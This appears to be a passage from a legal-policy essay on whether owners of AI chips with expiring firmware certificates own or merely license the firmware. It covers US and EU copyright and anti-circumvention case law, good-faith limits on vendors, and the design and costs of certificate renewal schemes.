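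The leading American case in vendors' favour is *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An architecture firm had bought upgrades to Autodesk's design software for $495 each instead of $3,750 for new licences. It had promised to destroy the old copies but sold them to Timothy Vernor, who resold some on eBay. The court held that a customer is a licensee rather than an owner of its copy if the copyright owner calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable restrictions on use. The firm therefore did not own the copies it sold, so Vernor's sales infringed copyright, and his customers would also infringe it by installing the program.

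A chip vendor could write firmware terms that pass all three parts of this test. The Malaysian company would then own 2,000 chips but have no right to run their firmware, at least under American law. It couldn't easily write its own firmware, because the chips accept only firmware signed by the vendor.

But the argument for a licence is weaker for a chip than for a disc. Autodesk's supporters argued that the value lay in the code, not the cheap disc that held it, whereas a chip buyer pays $30,000 for hardware. American copyright law also defines a copy as the physical object that contains the work, and here that object is the chip, which the vendor sold. Determann and Fellmeth (2001), in *Don't Judge a Sale by Its License*, argue that the word "licence" shouldn't decide the question, because a company can license its copyright and still sell a copy. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether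 Autodesk had misused its copyright, and misuse could have prevented it from enforcing its rights.

EU law favours the buyer. *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) protects computer programs, including those built into hardware. But once a copy is first sold in the EU by the copyright owner or with its consent, the owner loses the right to control resale of that copy there.

In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to downloaded software. Oracle sold database licences in blocks of 25 users, and UsedSoft bought and resold licences that customers didn't need, although Oracle's terms made them non-transferable. The Court held that a customer who pays a fee reflecting a copy's value and may use it indefinitely has bought the copy, and that later buyers may use it too. Otherwise, according to the extract in the case digest *Usedsoft Gmbh v Oracle International Corp*,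 suppliers could avoid the rule merely by calling the contract a licence.

The Court requires a reseller to make its own copy unusable, as Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported. Bloomberg Law's *Used Software Sales and Copyright Exhaustion in Europe* adds that a customer with more user rights than it needs can't split one licence and sell the surplus. Neither limit should be a problem for the German buyer, because the firmware goes with each chip when it is sold, and in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed customers to split a volume licence that covers separate copies.

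*UsedSoft* covers only rights of unlimited duration, so it doesn't apply when a vendor licenses extra speed for a year at a time or charges by use. But Intel's customers mostly unlocked circuits they already owned, and using a circuit doesn't copy a program. The vendor's control over such circuits therefore depends mainly on its contract and the lock.

Copyright is also territorial. Malaysian law governs what the Malaysian company does in Malaysia, and neither *Vernor* nor *UsedSoft* binds a court there.

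### Conditions and promises in a licence

Even if the firmware is only licensed, breaking the vendor's terms isn't always copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), reprinted in Boyle and Jenkins' *Anti-Circumvention*, a company sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider broke a contractual promise but didn't infringe copyright. To infringe, they had to breach a condition that limited the licence, in a way that involved one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying.

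Blizzard could have argued that running the game copies it into the computer's memory, so playing in breach of the terms was unlicensed copying. The court rejected that reasoning because any software company could then turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement. A chip vendor would face the same problem if its licence allowed owners to run the firmware only while they sent monthly reports. Failing to send a report does not involve copying, so the vendor could sue its own customer for breach of contract but would have no copyright claim against later owners.

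The court suggested in a footnote that unpaid fees may be treated differently. Copyright may therefore help a vendor collect payment for licensed capacity more than it helps enforce attestation.

Nvidia already limits where customers may use some of its software. Its February 2025 driver licence states that software for its GeForce and Titan consumer cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The restriction dates from December 2017, when it had an exception for blockchain processing. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) observed that the restriction forced data centres to buy Nvidia's more expensive products or switch to AMD.

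This wording is closer to a condition than Blizzard's was, because it limits the permission itself and installing a driver in a data centre makes a copy. A firmware licence that covered only named data centres might similarly give an American vendor a copyright claim if someone installed an update elsewhere. That claim would be weaker for firmware already in the chip when it moved. In the EU, according to the directive's preamble, a contract may not prohibit the loading and running needed to use a lawfully acquired copy.

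Nvidia's driver licence also ends automatically, without notice, if the customer breaks any term. A vendor could argue that an owner who keeps running the software is then copying it without permission, which would turn a breach of contract into copyright infringement. *MDY* didn't decide this point, and a German court might well reject such a harsh standard term. Suing Nvidia over the software ends the licence too. If firmware terms had the same rule, an owner could lose its licence by suing over an unfair refusal to renew a certificate.

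### Unlocking a chip

If an owner in the United States hires an engineer to remove the certificate check, the removal may violate section 1201 of the copyright statute. That section prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and selling tools for doing so. A vendor could sue under it without having a contract with the owner, but only if the lock protects the firmware and not just the hardware.

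In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), Lexmark's printers checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine, and Static Control sold microchips that passed the check. A federal appeals court held that the check blocked use of the printer but didn't control access to its program, which any buyer could read from the printer's memory. Petrie's design seems similar, since the firmware is already running when it blocks computation. If the firmware stayed encrypted until a valid certificate arrived, the vendor would have a better claim.

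American appeals courts also disagree about whether the bypass must be connected to infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Skylink sold a universal remote that bypassed the security code on Chamberlain's garage doors. The Federal Circuit held that buyers of a product have a right to use the software inside it, and added, "What the law authorizes, Chamberlain cannot revoke." But Chamberlain hadn't restricted its customers by contract, so the court didn't consider what would happen if it had.

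In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit refused to require a link with infringement. It held Glider's maker liable for helping players evade Warden, a Blizzard program that detected Glider and disconnected its users, even though the players weren't infringing copyright. It also held that a measure can control access by blocking it at the start or by revoking it later, a description that fits an expiring certificate well. A vendor would therefore prefer to sue in California, and an owner would rely on *Chamberlain*.

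*Anti-Circumvention* explains that US officials can grant exemptions from the ban every three years. They allowed phone unlocking in 2009 and restricted it in 2012, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014. These exemptions cover unlocking but not the sale of unlocking tools, so they would help only owners who can do the unlocking themselves.

The EU's software directive requires member states to act against people who distribute tools whose "sole intended purpose" is to help bypass a program's protection, or who possess them for commercial purposes. It doesn't directly ban an owner from unlocking its own chip, but a cloud company that kept such a tool could fall under this rule. The company could argue that the lock protects American export policy rather than a program, or that the tool has another purpose, such as repair.

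Changing the firmware to remove the check could still infringe copyright, but two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help owners. In *Top System* (2021), the Court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, even if this means disabling a function. A bug that makes the lock stop an honest owner's chip might count as an error, but a lock that works as the contract describes probably doesn't. In *Sony v Datel* (2024), the Court held that copyright in a program doesn't cover the changing values it stores in memory while it runs. Someone who altered the number on the chip's meter without changing the code could rely on that ruling.

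### Refusing renewal and sending a disabling command

A vendor that refuses to renew a certificate sends nothing to the chip, which makes several legal claims harder to establish. The American damage offence requires someone to transmit a program or command, and trespass requires interference with the goods. German criminal law punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm. Refusing renewal is therefore probably safer for the vendor than sending a disabling command.

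The vendor can also argue that it sold a limited product. If it disclosed before the sale that the chip runs for 90 days at a time, the buyer knew what it was getting and could pay less for it. Expiry then takes nothing from the buyer, just as a railway takes nothing from a passenger whose season ticket runs out.

The buyer's best reply is that the vendor created the need for renewal. Unlike a season ticket holder, who uses someone else's trains, this buyer paid $30,000 for its own machine, and only the vendor can supply the certificate. The vendor may have acted to stop the chip earlier, when it delivered the chip with a countdown inside. In the medical imaging software case described earlier, an American court was willing to treat the delivery of a time lock as a transmission. Consent at delivery could protect the vendor against the first buyer, but a later owner may not have known about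 the countdown.

After the battery case, German courts would have to decide whether a certificate is more like electricity from outside or like the battery's own ability to recharge. It has features of both. The chip needs the certificate only because its manufacturer designed it that way, so a German court could well treat refusing to renew the certificate of a fully paid chip as disguised self-help.

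The American model law that banned electronic self-help by software suppliers still allowed a program to stop itself at the end of an agreed period or after an agreed number of uses, but not as a remedy for breach of contract. By that standard, a licence for extra speed that ends after three years is acceptable. But a vendor that renews the licence for everyone except owners with missing reports is enforcing a promise to report, and should go to court to do so.

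Duties of good faith also limit the vendor. English courts generally require a company with discretion under a contract to use it honestly and rationally, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). American contracts include an implied duty of good faith. Under section 315 of Germany's Civil Code, a decision that a contract leaves to one party must normally be fair, and a court can replace one that isn't. A vendor that refused renewal to make a customer buy newer chips would probably lose under all three legal systems.

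Under German and EU rules on unfair terms, courts generally don't review clear terms that define the main product or its price. A vendor would argue that "90 days of operation, renewable" is the product. A court would probably look at the rest of the deal. If the vendor charged the full price of a chip and advertised years of use, the expiry term looks like a restriction on something the buyer already owns. A much lower price, with a separate fee for each period, would support the vendor's argument.

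### Safeguards for renewal

Several designs would reduce the vendor's power over honest owners:

| Design | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with no promise of renewal | The buyer knows the end date, and the vendor has no decision to make | Close to a lease, and hard to justify at full price |
| Automatic renewal on objective proof | The vendor can't refuse for unrelated reasons | A faulty location check can still stop an honest owner |
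| Reduced speed after expiry | The owner can save its work and keep some service | A smuggler keeps some computing power too |
| Independent issuer | A dispute with the vendor doesn't stop the chips | The owner must trust the issuer, and perhaps its government |
| Key or spare certificates in escrow | Chips can survive a long outage or the vendor's failure | Whoever steals them can run the chips |

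Automatic renewal is the best answer to the objection about good faith. The chip would sign a report of its identity, firmware and approximate location, and a server would issue the next certificate if the report matched the contract. A person should review any failed check.

Slowing chips instead of disabling them limits the damage from mistakes. At 10% of normal speed, the 2,000 chips in Malaysia would have the computing power of 200. But deliberately slowing a customer's computer can count as impairing it, so the vendor still needs consent.

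Petrie thinks chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a certificate, because they have conflicts of interest. He gives the example of a chipmaker that approves a questionable customer to avoid bad publicity. A chipmaker might also refuse an honest customer for commercial reasons. He suggests that a regulator decide and that the chipmaker only distribute the certificates. If a German buyer objected to depending on an American regulator, the parties could choose an issuer in a third country.

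Petrie also proposes requiring several signatures, or a fraction such as two-thirds of the approved regulators, so that one stolen key isn't enough. The exact rule matters for reliability. Suppose there are three issuers and each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an owner can't renew at a given moment is:

all three must sign: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

any two must sign: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

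With the two-signature rule, no single issuer can stop the chips, even if its government orders it to, and a thief would still need two keys.

### A 90-day certificate with 14 days' grace

Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example have certificates that last 90 days. The owner can renew from day 60, and each renewal moves the expiry date back by 90 days. After expiry, each chip runs normally for a 14-day grace period and then stops. The chips earn $3 an hour each, as before.

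**A server outage.** The vendor's renewal server fails on day 85 and stays down for 30 days. An owner that renewed on day 60 notices nothing. By renewing as soon as it can, it always has at least 44 days in hand (30 days before expiry plus 14 days' grace). An owner that waited until the last few days loses all its chips from day 104 to day 115:

10,000 × 11 × 24 × $3 = $7.92 million

Suppose an outage of the vendor's server stops an owner from renewing a certificate on its last day. If the contract allowed renewal up to that day, the owner would have a strong claim for breach, unless the contract capped the vendor's liability. Nvidia's driver licence, for instance, limits Nvidia's total liability to $5. A contract clause that extends every certificate during an outage wouldn't keep the chips running, because they check only for a valid signature and the time remaining. The owner needs emergency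 certificates that an escrow agent can release without the vendor's server.

On day 50, an auditor reports that 40 chips are missing. The owner says they are at a repair centre. The vendor refuses to renew any certificates until an expert resolves the dispute, which happens on day 110. All 10,000 chips stop for six days, which costs $4.32 million. If the vendor had renewed the certificates of the other 9,960 chips, the cost would have been at most $17,280.

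The contract should therefore allow the vendor to withhold renewal only from the disputed chips, and to issue short-term certificates for those whose location can still be verified. Expiry does give the owner more time to respond than a sudden shutdown command would. Here, the owner had 54 days between the audit and the shutdown to ask a court to order renewal.

**A resale.** On day 20, the German company sells 2,000 chips to the Malaysian company. They can run for another 84 days without anyone's permission, which is worth:

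2,000 × 84 × 24 × $3 = $12.1 million

After that, the Malaysian company needs a renewal from the vendor. Before renewing, the vendor can ask the company to identify itself, sign the three conditions and prove that the export was legal. If the company agrees, the vendor gets a direct contract with it, which the original sale did not provide. But if the vendor knows that the chips left Germany illegally, American export law may forbid the renewal, because it could count as servicing them.

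A buyer that didn't know about the certificates has a fairer complaint. It paid for chips that stop working within three months, and its claim against the insolvent seller is worth little. The vendor could prevent this by printing the limit on the hardware and letting anyone check a chip's expiry date online. If the vendor does neither, a court may doubt that it sold a limited product.

A smuggler would renew the certificate just before moving the chips. The chips could then run for up to 134 days (30 left on the old certificate, 90 on the new one and 14 of grace). That use is worth $9,648 per chip, or about a third of the original price. Certificates of 30 days, renewable in the last ten and with seven days' grace, would cut the maximum to 47 days. They would also shorten the longest outage that an owner who renews promptly can withstand, from 44 days to 17.
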